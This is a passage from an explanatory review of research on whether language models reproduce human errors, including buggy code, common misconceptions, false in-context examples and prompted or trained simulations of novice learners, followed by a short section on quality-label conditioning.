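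The growing gap between Codex's performance after correct examples and after buggy ones shows that buggy examples still hurt larger models, but not that larger models copied bugs more readily. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling* that larger versions of Codex still wrote more correct code after buggy examples than smaller versions did. The gap could also grow without any change in how strongly the examples affect a model. Suppose a small model solves 10% of problems after correct examples and 8% after buggy ones, while a large model solves 40% and 32%. The gap grows from 2 points to 8, but both models lose a fifth of their successes.

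Chen and colleagues responded to the objection that odd input simply threw Codex off. They argued that the bugs were common, such as off-by-one errors and single-character slips, in code that compiles and often runs without an error message. Each buggy example is therefore familiar, but three in a row, each below a careful description that lists correct outputs, may be much rarer. They also supported their reply with argument rather than measurement. A direct test would be to check whether Codex's new mistakes are of the same kinds as those in the prompt, which would suggest imitation, or of every kind, which would suggest confusion.

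The design otherwise suits the definition of a deliberate error well. The new problem stays the same, and solutions to other problems do not reveal its answer. Both sets of examples use the same format, so format cannot explain the difference in results. However, the results are average success rates, and the full-sized Codex solved fewer than a third of such problems in one ordinary attempt. A lower average shows that Codex became less likely to write working code, but not that it could reliably solve any particular problem it failed.

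### A bug in the function itself

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put bugs in the opening lines of functions and asked models to write the rest. They made 1,896 flawed openings from correct solutions to some of the problems in the Codex test set. To make each one, they replaced an operator with its opposite, such as plus with minus, and cut the solution off at a later line. They kept only changes that made the original solution fail a test.

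The table shows how often the finished function passed all its tests. It includes results for models given only the description, and for a procedure that rewrites the most suspicious line before the model continues.

| Model | Correct opening | Buggy opening | No opening | Buggy opening, suspicious line rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 43.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 14.1% |
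| CodeGen, 2 billion | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% | 24.9% |
| InCoder, 1 billion | 41.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| InCoder, 6 billion | 50.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% | 16.4% |

Reversing a single operator eliminated nearly all the successes. Dinh and colleagues also found a similar effect with real mistakes when they compared rejected programs from coding contests with the same users' later, accepted versions. Success rates fell from 24.1–37.8% with the accepted openings to 1.2–4.3% with the rejected ones.

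These drops are far larger than imitation alone could explain. CodeGen's 54.9% comes from starting with a correct opening, which gives away part of the answer. Starting from only the description, it solves 9.3%. Imitation could therefore explain at most the fall from 9.3% to 3.1%, and another explanation for that fall is that the model has to build on a wrong line.

In one problem, a function should report whether a bank balance ever drops below zero, but the altered line subtracts each deposit instead of adding it. The model can still make the function work by reversing the later check to test whether the balance rises above zero. This takes more insight than writing the function normally. Dinh and colleagues note that a correct continuation may not be feasible for some buggy openings.

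Dinh and colleagues also inspected the failures of the larger CodeGen model. In 90% of the instances, its common completions were the same after the buggy opening as after the correct one. In other cases, the model changed its completion but still failed to work around the bug. The researchers suspect that the model is insensitive to small changes in code or falls back on patterns that were common in training, and either would make these incapacity errors.

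A programmer who types a minus by accident usually carries on as if it were a plus, so a perfect predictor of that programmer would also leave the rest of the function unchanged. The unchanged completions are therefore consistent with both a model that fails to detect the bug and one that predicts the programmer will miss it.

The rewriting procedure gives some evidence that the model could have done better. It finds the line containing the token whose probability falls furthest below that of the most likely alternative, and has the larger InCoder model rewrite that line. When the same InCoder model also completed the function, its success rose from 1.0% to 16.4%, more than double its score from the description alone. So it could often replace the faulty line, but ordinary completion doesn't let it change earlier lines. The procedure assumes that the code contains a bug, which is a useful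 hint. On the real contest programs, it raised this model's success only from 1.8% to 5.1%, while discarding the opening gave 6.4%.

The Codex experiment is the better test of imitation because the bugs were in finished functions that the new code did not need to use, so Codex could still have written a correct solution below them. In Dinh and colleagues' experiment, the bug also made a correct solution harder to write, and that effect can't be separated from the bug's influence on the model.

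### Bugs the model may have seen in training

A model can also reproduce a human bug when the preceding code is correct. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 126 studies for *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*. They trace bugs in generated code partly to flaws in the human code used for training and partly to the models' own limits, such as a tendency to invent functions that don't exist or misunderstand what a program is for.

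Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models copy bugs, using 16,899 mistakes that developers had made in public Java projects and later fixed. Their paper, *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, covers only bugs that fit in a single statement. The researchers gave each model the code before each bug and checked whether its continuation matched the bug or the fix.

The largest Codex model wrote almost twice as many of the known bugs (4,452) as of the fixes (2,267). The other 10,180 continuations matched neither. The researchers read 401 of these and judged about 90% to be wrong in some other way, so most of the model's errors were not copies of the developer's.

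The dataset contains only places where a programmer made a mistake, and such bugs occur about once in 1,600 lines, so the ratio does not mean that Codex writes more bad code than good. A model that predicted these programmers perfectly would have reproduced all 16,899 bugs.

Larger models produced fewer bugs relative to fixes. In the CodeGen family, the ratio fell from 1.94 for the smallest model to 1.30 for the largest. As the models grew and predicted human code better, they produced more of both, with bugs rising from 3,709 to 4,299 and fixes from 1,911 to 3,296.

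Jesse and colleagues then tried to improve the code by having another model describe the fixed version in a comment, which they inserted above the line. With this comment, the largest Codex model produced 5,149 fixes and 5,329 bugs. The prompt fails Barnes's test for fairness, since a description of the correct line would help a human too. But when the comment was written from the buggy version, fixes still rose by 71%, while bugs rose by 36%.

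The researchers suggest that even a slightly wrong comment leads Codex to draw on more reliable, well-commented code. If so, the original bugs would partly reflect the low skill implied by uncommented code. A simpler explanation is that even a flawed comment indicates roughly what the next line is for, which would make both the bug and the fix easier to find. The flawed comments also made the ratio worse in every CodeGen and PolyCoder model, so the evidence that implied skill matters is weak.

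Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) used the same 16,899 pairs in *Model See, Model Do?* to examine whether models write bugs because they remember them. The models had been trained wholly or partly on Stack v2, a public collection of code. The researchers used a tool that checks whether a piece of code is in that collection to sort the pairs by whether the bug, the fix, both or neither had probably been in the training data. They did not measure how often each appeared.

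The table gives results for StarCoder2-7B on two of the several measures used to compare the two versions. One compares the average probability (geometric mean) of the tokens in each version, and the other compares the probability of the least likely token in each.

| Version found in the training data | Share of pairs | Fix preferred, by average probability | Fix preferred, by least likely token |
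|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 14% | 62% | 68% |
| Both | 13% | 51% | 73% |
| Neither | 67% | 57% | 76% |
| Only the bug | 7% | 44% | 78% |

The model tends to give a higher average probability to whichever version was in its training data. When Al-Kaswan and colleagues give more weight to the least likely token, the fix scores better in every group. They conclude that the model "knows" the fix should be more probable but can still write the bug when it samples.

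That conclusion goes too far. If the least likely token measured knowledge of correct code, seeing the fix in training should not weaken the preference for it, yet the preference is weakest for pairs where only the fix was in the training data. Length may explain part of the pattern, because a longer statement has more chances to contain an unlikely token. The fix is the longer version in 59% of those pairs, compared with 48% of pairs where only the bug was in the data.

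Al-Kaswan and colleagues had the models write five continuations for each place. In every group, the five included the bug but not the fix more often than the fix but not the bug. The difference was greatest when only the bug had been in the training data. Having only the fix in the training data helped StarCoder2 modestly and another model, SmolLM3, hardly at all.

Length could also matter, because the chance of writing a whole statement is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 90%, the model writes a 25-token statement in full 7.2% of the time and a 30-token statement 4.2% of the time. A bug that leaves something out can therefore appear more often than its fix, even if the individual tokens in both are equally likely.

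Memorisation can explain at most part of this preference, since the models also favoured bugs in the 67% of pairs where the tool found neither version. These bugs may be natural mistakes to make at that point in the code, which a model can predict without having seen the particular line. Jesse and colleagues found that the bugs Codex reproduced had survived for a median of 265 commits (saved changes to a project) before someone fixed them, compared with 106 for those where Codex wrote the fix. Long-lived bugs may look more natural to both people and models. They also have more time to spread into copies of the project, and so into the training data.

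Neither study changed the author's apparent skill while giving the model no other help. They show that models reproduce known human errors, but not how many of those errors the same models could reliably have avoided.

### Common misconceptions and faulty logic

In 2022, Lin and colleagues released TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. McKenzie and colleagues note that larger models were less likely than smaller ones to answer these questions correctly. They classify this as "unwanted imitation", because larger models are better at predicting patterns of every kind, including misinformation and bad reasoning.

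This explanation makes sense, but a falling score cannot show that a model had the true answer available. Putting the same question in a context that suggests a better-informed writer, without hinting at the answer, would settle this. Repeated sampling would not, as with shared blunders in chess.

McKenzie and colleagues looked for more cases through the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, only one of them for a task in the unwanted imitation category. The failures on the other winning tasks seemed to have different causes, such as models doing an easier task that resembled the real one.

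The winning task tests a form of argument called modus tollens: if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false. One example states that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that he doesn't have a dog. The model must decide whether it follows that John has no pet. That conclusion is correct, but people often get this kind of inference wrong. In most model families, small models scored close to 100% and larger ones close to 0%.

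Two details weaken the case for imitation. The correct answer was "yes" every time, so a small model could get full marks just by tending to say yes. And when McKenzie and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to paid workers, the workers' answers matched the correct ones 98.8% of the time, so a model that faithfully imitated them would have passed. The workers could use the internet, though, so writers of ordinary text may well do worse.

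The trend later reversed. Two versions of GPT-4, one of them trained further on human feedback, were almost always right, and the two largest models in Google's PaLM family did better than the next largest. If the larger models had failed because they were better at predicting human mistakes, we might expect still larger ones to fail too, unless they recognised that a logic question calls for careful reasoning. The reversal also fits a simpler explanation, that the middle-sized models could not yet do the logic and the largest could.

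Another winning task asks a model to repeat sentences exactly, including one with a misspelling such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the misspelling, but larger ones more often corrected it, against the instructions. Training to follow instructions made this worse in two model families. Errors in a prompt therefore do not always lead to more errors, because a word misspelled once in ordinary text is usually spelled correctly elsewhere.

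### False examples and earlier layers

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested whether models copy the particular errors in their prompts, which the Codex experiment did not check. They gave 11 models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The labels were correct in one condition and consistently swapped in another, where every member of a class had the same wrong label.

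On average over 14 datasets, the language model GPT-J was right 65.5% of the time after examples with correct labels and 37.4% after examples with swapped ones. On datasets with more than two classes, it chose the label that the swap would give more often as it saw more false examples, and after 40 it did so twice as often as at the start. A model that was merely confused should have spread its wrong answers over all the wrong labels, so GPT-J was copying the pattern of errors.

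Copying a consistent pattern isn't always a mistake, though. Someone who sees 40 positive reviews labelled "negative" might conclude that the label has a new meaning and use it that way. Halawi and colleagues also tried prompts in which only half the labels were wrong, so a new meaning wouldn't explain them. After 40 examples, accuracy was still 12 percentage points lower than with correct labels, compared with 28 points lower when all the labels were swapped.

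The researchers then looked for better answers inside the networks, using a method called the logit lens to read the intermediate layers. Sandmann and colleagues later read moves from Leela's layers in much the same way. In GPT-J, accuracy after true and false examples was about the same until layer 13 or 14, then rose with true examples and fell with false ones. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised accuracy after false examples from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered it after true examples only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

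| Model | False examples, full network | False examples, late layers off | Correct examples, full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% |

For GPT-J, stopping at an intermediate layer recovered about 37% of the accuracy lost to the false examples. The gains for the other two models in the table were much smaller, and GPT-NeoX's was within the margin of error. So the intermediate layers did give more accurate answers than the final output, but less accurate ones than the models gave after correct examples.

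Halawi and colleagues traced some of the copying to attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. A few heads in GPT-J's late layers attend to earlier examples of the same class and raise the probability of those examples' labels. If the examples label vegetables as "sport", these heads make the model more likely to label a beet "sport" too. The researchers picked five such heads using an artificial task, then switched them off on the 14 real datasets. The gap in accuracy between correct and incorrect examples shrank by 38.9% on average, while accuracy after correct examples barely changed. Switching off five random heads had little effect.

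This experiment is more like Jiao and colleagues' experiments on Maia-2 than like the other studies of language models. The model can do the task, the examples determine whether it does, and a small change to the network restores some of the right answers without any training. The experiment does not establish that the model represents the writer of the examples as unskilled, because an attention head that copies labels from similar cases would produce the same errors without any estimate of skill.

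### Does the effect last in newer models?

Recent experiments show that bad examples still mislead some current small models, including post-trained ones. Of the 11 models that Halawi and colleagues tested earlier, three had been further trained to follow instructions, and their intermediate layers also did better than their output after false examples.

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studies four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It uses two tasks that a model can solve only by learning a rule from the examples in the prompt. In one, the model has to work out which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for. If 3 ? 4 = 7 and 2 ? 6 = 8, the symbol means addition. In the other, the model learns invented words for familiar things. The researchers corrupted one example, for instance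 by multiplying instead of adding, and left the rest correct.

A single false example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. The drop persisted even with seven correct examples alongside the false one. The models were copying the error itself, as GPT-J had done. In the arithmetic task, when the false example turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B followed the false rule 81% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 71%.

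This is harder to call faithful imitation. If one example in eight is wrong, a model that expects the writer to keep erring at that rate should lose about 12 points of accuracy when it samples its answers and none when it gives its most likely answer. The larger drops suggest that the models give the false example too much weight. The size of the drop also depended on where the false example came in the list, but every example was equally good evidence of the rule, so an ideal imitator with no other information would have no reason to treat them differently.

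The internal evidence only partly resembles Halawi and colleagues' findings. Linear probes found both the correct and the false rule in the early and middle layers, and the logit lens showed the model settling on one only in the late layers. In one set of results, the final probability of the correct rule fell from 0.53 to 0.39 when the researchers added a false example, and the false rule's rose from zero to 0.22. The correct rule stayed ahead on average, but by a much smaller margin.

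Jiao, Wang and Hu also switched off up to ten attention heads that reacted strongly to the false example. This improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms for Llama-3.2-3B, but by no more than 2% for Qwen3-4B. The heads are therefore a cause of the errors, though a minor one in some models. Since a model could not know the answers to these tasks beforehand, the errors show trouble weighing evidence more than a failure to use stored knowledge.

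The evidence suggests that trends differ between kinds of imitated error. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that base models, including SmolLM3 from 2025, still reproduce known bugs more often than fixes. On modus tollens, however, the early decline in accuracy had reversed by GPT-4. The only difference McKenzie and colleagues knew of between the two GPT-4 versions was that one had extra training, so it is unclear whether size or training caused the reversal.

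Reasoning before answering may matter more than either. In the running-total experiment described earlier, errors inserted into the history still reduced the accuracy of larger models, but not of models that reasoned at length first. A model that recalculates a sum does not have to rely on the wrong total above it. Subtle bugs are harder to check than sums, and the newer models in the studies of bugs and conflicting examples have at most 15 billion parameters. Those studies' results are therefore a poor guide to how often the strongest reasoning models copy errors they could have avoided.

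## Can a language model make a novice's mistakes when asked to?

The experiments on buggy code and false examples showed a model mistakes and measured how many more it made. A more direct approach is to tell the model to answer as a beginner would. If this works, trainee teachers could practise on simulated pupils, and exam writers could estimate a question's difficulty before any child sees it.

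Post-trained models often imitate novices poorly. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call this the "competence paradox": a model trained to be broadly capable is asked to show partial knowledge. They argue that a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge keeps shaping its reasoning while it plays a beginner.

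### The right mistakes

Making a language model reproduce a novice's mistakes is harder than lowering its score, which one could do by replacing some of its answers with random ones. For example, the model might have to imitate a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit in each column from the larger one.

| Problem | Correct answer | This pupil's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 58 − 23 | 35 | 35 |
| 62 − 38 | 24 | 36 |
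| 71 − 48 | 23 | 37 |

A simulator that answered 35, 19 and 50 would get the same score as this pupil, but a trainee teacher could not work out from its answers what the pupil had misunderstood.

Yuan and colleagues therefore set three requirements. A simulated pupil should apply a misconception consistently to every problem where it matters. Its mistakes and explanations should follow from what the pupil knows and doesn't know, and stay stable across similar problems and over a long conversation. On everything else, it should perform at the pupil's level, without expert shortcuts or random noise. Older simulated students had explicit rules for each faulty procedure, which make errors easy to trace but take a lot of work to write and don't extend well to open conversation.

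### Simulated pupils on a reading test

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, tested the simplest kind of request. They had 71,789 answers to 750 questions about short texts, from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They told six language models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old in Norway would, and added that the student "may not always answer correctly".

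Besides average scores, they compared the distributions of individual scores using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. To find out how much two groups of real pupils differ, they split the school classes into halves. The table shows three of the six models.

| Who answered | Average score | Divergence from the first half's scores |
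|---|---|---|
| Pupils, first half of the classes | 68.7% | – |
| Pupils, second half | 66.1% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95.6% | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 |

Every model scored at least 95.6%. Random guessing came closer to the pupils' distribution than any model did, because its scores were widely spread while the models' scores bunched near the top. The more capable models from OpenAI and Google were less realistic than the cheaper ones, and writing the whole prompt in Norwegian did not solve the problem.

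The wording of the prompt may explain part of the result. It calls for a typical pupil's answer, which is the right one whenever more than half of pupils get the question right. A model that could predict exactly how often pupils missed each question could therefore still score close to 100%, as with top-choice play in chess. The prompt also describes a single pupil instead of a class of strong and weak readers, so it does little to make a model's performance vary. The models may be better at predicting which questions are hard than their scores suggest.

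Balog and Bakken's remedy was to limit the model's memory. In their simulator, the model reads the text, notes down a restricted number of facts, and answers the questions from those notes alone. This brought the scores closer to the pupils'. But the resulting mistakes are incapacity errors, since the model no longer has all the information it needs.

### Knowledge that leaks back in

A prompt can also describe the pupil's misconceptions in detail. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated pupils, each with a written profile of what it knew, what it misunderstood and how it reasoned. Teachers had practised on them in three scenarios, two in mathematics and one in science.

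The researchers examined 130 conversations in which human annotators had found the simulated pupil departing from its profile. In 37% to 67% of the departures, depending on the scenario, the pupil used knowledge or methods it should not have had. In 8% to 12%, it was too aware of its own thinking, for example by recognising its misconception. Since the sample included only conversations with departures, these figures don't measure how often these problems occur in general.

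To test when the leaks recurred, Xu and colleagues gave several models the teacher's question that had come just before each leak, both alone and after the original conversation. GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original pupils in these scenarios, broke the subtraction profile in 61.7% of attempts with the question alone and 88.3% with the conversation. In the science scenario, the rate rose from 21.6% to 37.3%. The comparison is slightly unfair to this model, because the researchers had picked conversations in which it had already failed. But most of the other models also leaked more with the conversation than without it. One possible reason is that the model has to keep its misconception while responding helpfully to a teacher who is trying to correct it.

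More capable models generally leaked less, which seems to contradict the Norwegian results. Differences in the prompts may explain this. A profile states the misconception, so a model that is better at following instructions has something specific to follow. The Norwegian prompt left the model to work out where a pupil would fail. However, in conversations, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more at its high reasoning setting than with reasoning turned off.

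### Convincing bugs in Java

Teachers may find an invented mistake convincing even if students seldom make it. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models for programs that compiled but contained exactly one logical error. They compared the results with 74,080 distinct faulty programs that students had written for the same 37 beginners' exercises.

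Two annotators then judged 401 programs without knowing who had written them. They attributed 83.7% of those by Claude Sonnet 4, the most student-like model, to students. They also rated its errors more plausible than the students' errors (4.27 out of 5 against 3.78). But Keramati and colleagues don't report how often the annotators recognised students' programs, so the annotators may have answered "student" most of the time.

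The mix of errors was less realistic. Faulty conditions, such as a wrong comparison in an if-statement, made up 46.4% of the model's errors and 24.9% of the students'. Errors that fit no single named type, often because several things had gone wrong at once, appeared in 28.3% of student programs and 7.1% of the model's. Keramati and colleagues call the model an "idealized novice". Their instruction to include exactly one error must have contributed to the difference, because it ruled out the programs with several errors that real beginners write.

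They also measured how many structural edits separated each generated program from a similar one by a student. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 16 to 25 edits, depending on the prompt, and GPT-5 averaged 81 to 101. This measure covers the whole program, so GPT-5 may have put ordinary bugs into unusually written code. A close match also shows only that some student made a similar mistake, not how common the mistake is.

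### Playing a young child

Models have had more success with a mistake well known to psychologists. In a standard test of reasoning about other minds, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves. His mother moves it to a drawer, and the child taking the test has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, because they know the chocolate is there. From about age four, most children say the cupboard.

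In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations that contained this test or a similar one. Overall, the answers became more accurate and the language more complex as the simulated child got older. Both models did well as six-year-olds, so they could solve the problem. A child's age gives no hint about where Maxi will look, so the extra errors at younger ages meet the definition of deliberate error, at least on average. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) calls "downplay" a semantic shortcut and instead describes models as able to simulate characters of varying ability, which is all the definition used here requires.

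The imitation was far from exact, since GPT-4 was often right about the chocolate even when playing a one-year-old. This was also an easy case. Milička and colleagues left out irrelevant answers when they calculated accuracy, so the only wrong answer that counted was the drawer, which is the child's mistake.

In one conversation, the model played a two-year-old and correctly answered "Cupboard!" It then added a note that a child of this age would not understand Maxi's belief and would expect him to look where the chocolate had last been, which the model wrongly said was the cupboard. The model could describe the child's limitation in general terms but did not make the mistake that follows from it.

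The form of the prompt also mattered. Some prompts stated the child's age, while others gave no age and began with about 100 lines of a real child's conversation. Milička and colleagues judged the real conversations the most effective way to simulate a particular age group, but GPT-4 was too accurate with some of them and did better when it first explained the psychology.

### Training on novices' own answers

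Developers can train a model on what novices did instead of describing a novice to it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in two stages in *StudentSim*. For chess, they first trained a language model on 100,000 records from 100 Lichess players, then trained a separate copy for each of 30 other players on 1,000 of that player's records. Some records included a tutor's explanation of a mistake and the corrected move.

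| Chess simulator | Matches the player's move | Gives the corrected move after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 51% | 91% |
| Maia-2 | 45% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted to play the student | 23% | 72% |

StudentSim also beat GPT-5.4 on both measures in mathematics and in English as a second language. The chess scores have limitations, however. Move-matching includes good moves as well as mistakes, and GPT-5.4's low score could partly reflect weak chess. Maia-2 cannot read an explanation. In the last column, a simulator also gets credit for reaching the right move whether or not the real player would have, so one that learned everything at once would get full marks.

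Where real answers are scarce, developers can manufacture the errors. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PS²*, trained a weaker language model on wrong answers that another model had written, some with misunderstood concepts and others with badly executed steps. They then blended it with a strong model. At each step of an answer, both models give every possible token a score z, and the blend is

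z(p) = (1 − p) z_weak + p z_strong,

where p is between 0 and 1. Suppose that the strong model scores the right token 4 points above a wrong one, and the weak model scores it 2 points below. The gap in the blend is then 6p − 2. If these are the only two tokens, the chance of the right one is 12% at p = 0, 73% at p = 0.5 and 98% at p = 1. When students' test scores are available, Liu and colleagues choose the p that gives the closest score.

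The simulated answers were closer to students' answers than prompted models' answers were. The method gives fine control over how often the simulated student errs, but the kinds of errors come from another model's predictions of what students do. The method also doesn't show whether a single model can hold back an ability, because the better answers come partly from a second network.

### Centaur

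The largest attempt to train a language model on human choices is a psychology study, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024). It trained a small set of parameters added to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Only the people's responses counted towards the loss. On new participants, the average loss fell from 0.58 to 0.44, so the typical probability the model gave to a person's choice rose from 56% to 64%. Centaur also predicted people's responses better than Llama did in kinds of experiments missing from its training data, including one on logical reasoning.

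These scores measure how well the model predicts each choice after seeing the person's real earlier choices. Critics point out that this is much easier than behaving like a person. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a game where a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, and the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. A model that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice will be right on most turns, but if it played the game itself, it would never switch machines.

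When Centaur played such a game alone, it responded only weakly to the change, and in some runs didn't adapt at all. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, it made many more mistakes than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by losing track of the current one. Namazova and colleagues also found unrealistic behaviour on a task where Binz and colleagues had reported a good match, but the two teams used different measures.

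*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat specialised models of human behaviour even when its input contained no psychological task, and that much of its advantage came from patterns in the sequence of choices. If so, Centaur predicts some human errors correctly without relying on the problem the person faced. Science (2025) also reports critics' objections that Centaur is too capable in other respects, since it recalls too many digits and responds with superhuman reaction times.

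### What post-training changes

The prompted models in the Norwegian, Java and tutoring studies had all been through post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of post-training by comparing base models with their post-trained versions, using 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. In almost every pair, the base model predicted the participants' responses better.

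The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason, but it has grown in newer models. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. Reasoning tasks had some of the largest gaps, as expected if training for correct answers removes human biases. The post-trained models' most likely answers matched people's less often than the base models' did, so post-training did more than make the models more certain of the same predictions.

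Post-training also narrows the variety of a model's answers to questions that have no correct answer. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested three matched pairs of models on 59 survey questions about economics. In "emulation", a model answered many times as an individual participant, and the researchers added up the answers. In "estimation", the model stated what share of people would choose each option. The table gives the average distance from the real survey results, so lower is better. Giving every option an equal share would produce a distance of 0.582.

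| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

The base models were better at producing a realistic range of answers, and the post-trained ones were generally better at describing it. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model answers as an assistant playing a person, so the same character shapes every simulated person's answers. They acknowledge that a loss of randomness alone could have the same effect. Either way, a model can describe how a population answers without being able to answer as its members would. Researchers could test whether the same is true of mistakes by asking the models in the Norwegian study what share of pupils would miss each question.

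*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tracked particular human errors as OpenAI's models changed, using 150 puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. Many people say the camera costs 40 cents, but it costs 20.

| Who answered | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
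|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

Davinci-003 fell for the puzzles more often than people did. This could still be imitation, because the researchers set the temperature to zero, which exaggerates shared errors, but a model that could not solve the puzzles might produce the same result. Trick questions, such as which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, did more to rule out ignorance. The researchers counted "Gaudí" as a human-like slip only if the model could say, when asked separately, that the church is in Barcelona. Davinci-003 made such slips on 72% of the questions, and people on 64%.

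Later training probably caused much of the improvement, since ChatGPT-3.5 came from further training of davinci-003 and was likely a similar size. But davinci-003 had already been trained on human feedback, so the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of post-training. The later models may also have been trained on similar puzzles. Written reasoning explains little of ChatGPT-4's success, because it still got 88% of the puzzles right when Hagendorff and colleagues told it to give only a short answer.

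### Training, prompts or missing data?

Training for correctness, weak prompts and a lack of data on how novices err could each explain why models imitate novices poorly. The matched comparisons give the most direct evidence that post-training matters, but they mostly measure choices and opinions. None of the studies of simulated pupils described here compared a prompted model with its own base version, so we can't say how much of the gap between the Norwegian pupils' 69% and the models' 96% or more comes from post-training. Further training also doesn't have to make a model less human. On experiments outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than its starting model by 0.28 standard deviations.

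Better prompts sometimes help, as the real children's conversations did. But facts about a person may not be enough. When Binz and colleagues added participants' age, education and similar details to the prompt, predictions of individual responses hardly changed for either base or post-trained models. Keramati and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 produced a realistic mix of programming bugs only after researchers told it which errors were common and how often they occurred. That prompt worked by supplying data, so the result also supports the third explanation.

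Chess models learn from millions of games labelled with the players' ratings. Language models probably see far less of beginners' wrong work, and seldom with any record of what the beginner knew. This could explain why the models in the Java results made mistakes on request but not in the same proportions as students. A simulated pupil drops a misconception when a teacher asks questions, even if the misconception has been fully described. Missing data cannot explain this, and training for correct and helpful answers is the more likely cause.

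A direct test would give matched base and post-trained models the same pupil's past answers and ask them to predict that pupil's next mistakes. If the base model did well with a few answers and the post-trained model did not, post-training would be the main obstacle. If both needed hundreds of answers, the main obstacle would be a lack of data.

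## Does asking for an expert bring out better performance?

If a model performs below its ability because the context suggests a weak author, a context that suggests a strong author should improve its performance. Karvonen's skill vector improved a chess model's play, though mainly in games where random opening moves had made the play look weak. Developers can also train a model to respond to such requests by labeling each training example with the quality of its source, then supplying the best label when they use the model.

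### How a quality label selects

Suppose a developer has thousands of programs written for the same exercise, and reviewers have marked each one as high or low quality. A model learns to predict the program y from the exercise x and the mark. By Bayes' rule, its ideal prediction for the mark "high" is

p(y | x, high) = p(y | x) · p(high | x, y) / p(high | x).

With the label, each program's probability is its usual probability times how often reviewers rate such programs highly, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

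| Kind of program | Probability without a label | Reviewers mark it "high" | Probability with the label "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and correct | 5% | 90% | 16% |
| Slow but correct | 35% | 50% | 63% |
| Wrong | 60% | 10% | 21% |
| A better method that nobody used | 0% | – | 0% |

The label nearly doubles the chance of a correct program, from 40% to 79%. The model still writes a wrong one 21% of the time because reviewers sometimes approved wrong programs, and it reproduces their mistakes along with the programmers'. The slow solution also remains far more likely than the fast one, and a method with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the label. A real network generalises, so it might write a program that isn't in its data, but the label only makes it favour some of the recorded behaviours over others.

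To keep models from imitating bugs, the appendix of the Codex paper proposed labeling training code by quality, then asking for high quality when the model is in use. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They used an automatic scorer to rate short segments of the training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one. They then had the model write after the "good" marker. This reduced unwanted output up to tenfold compared with ordinary pretraining, and the model did about as well on other tasks.

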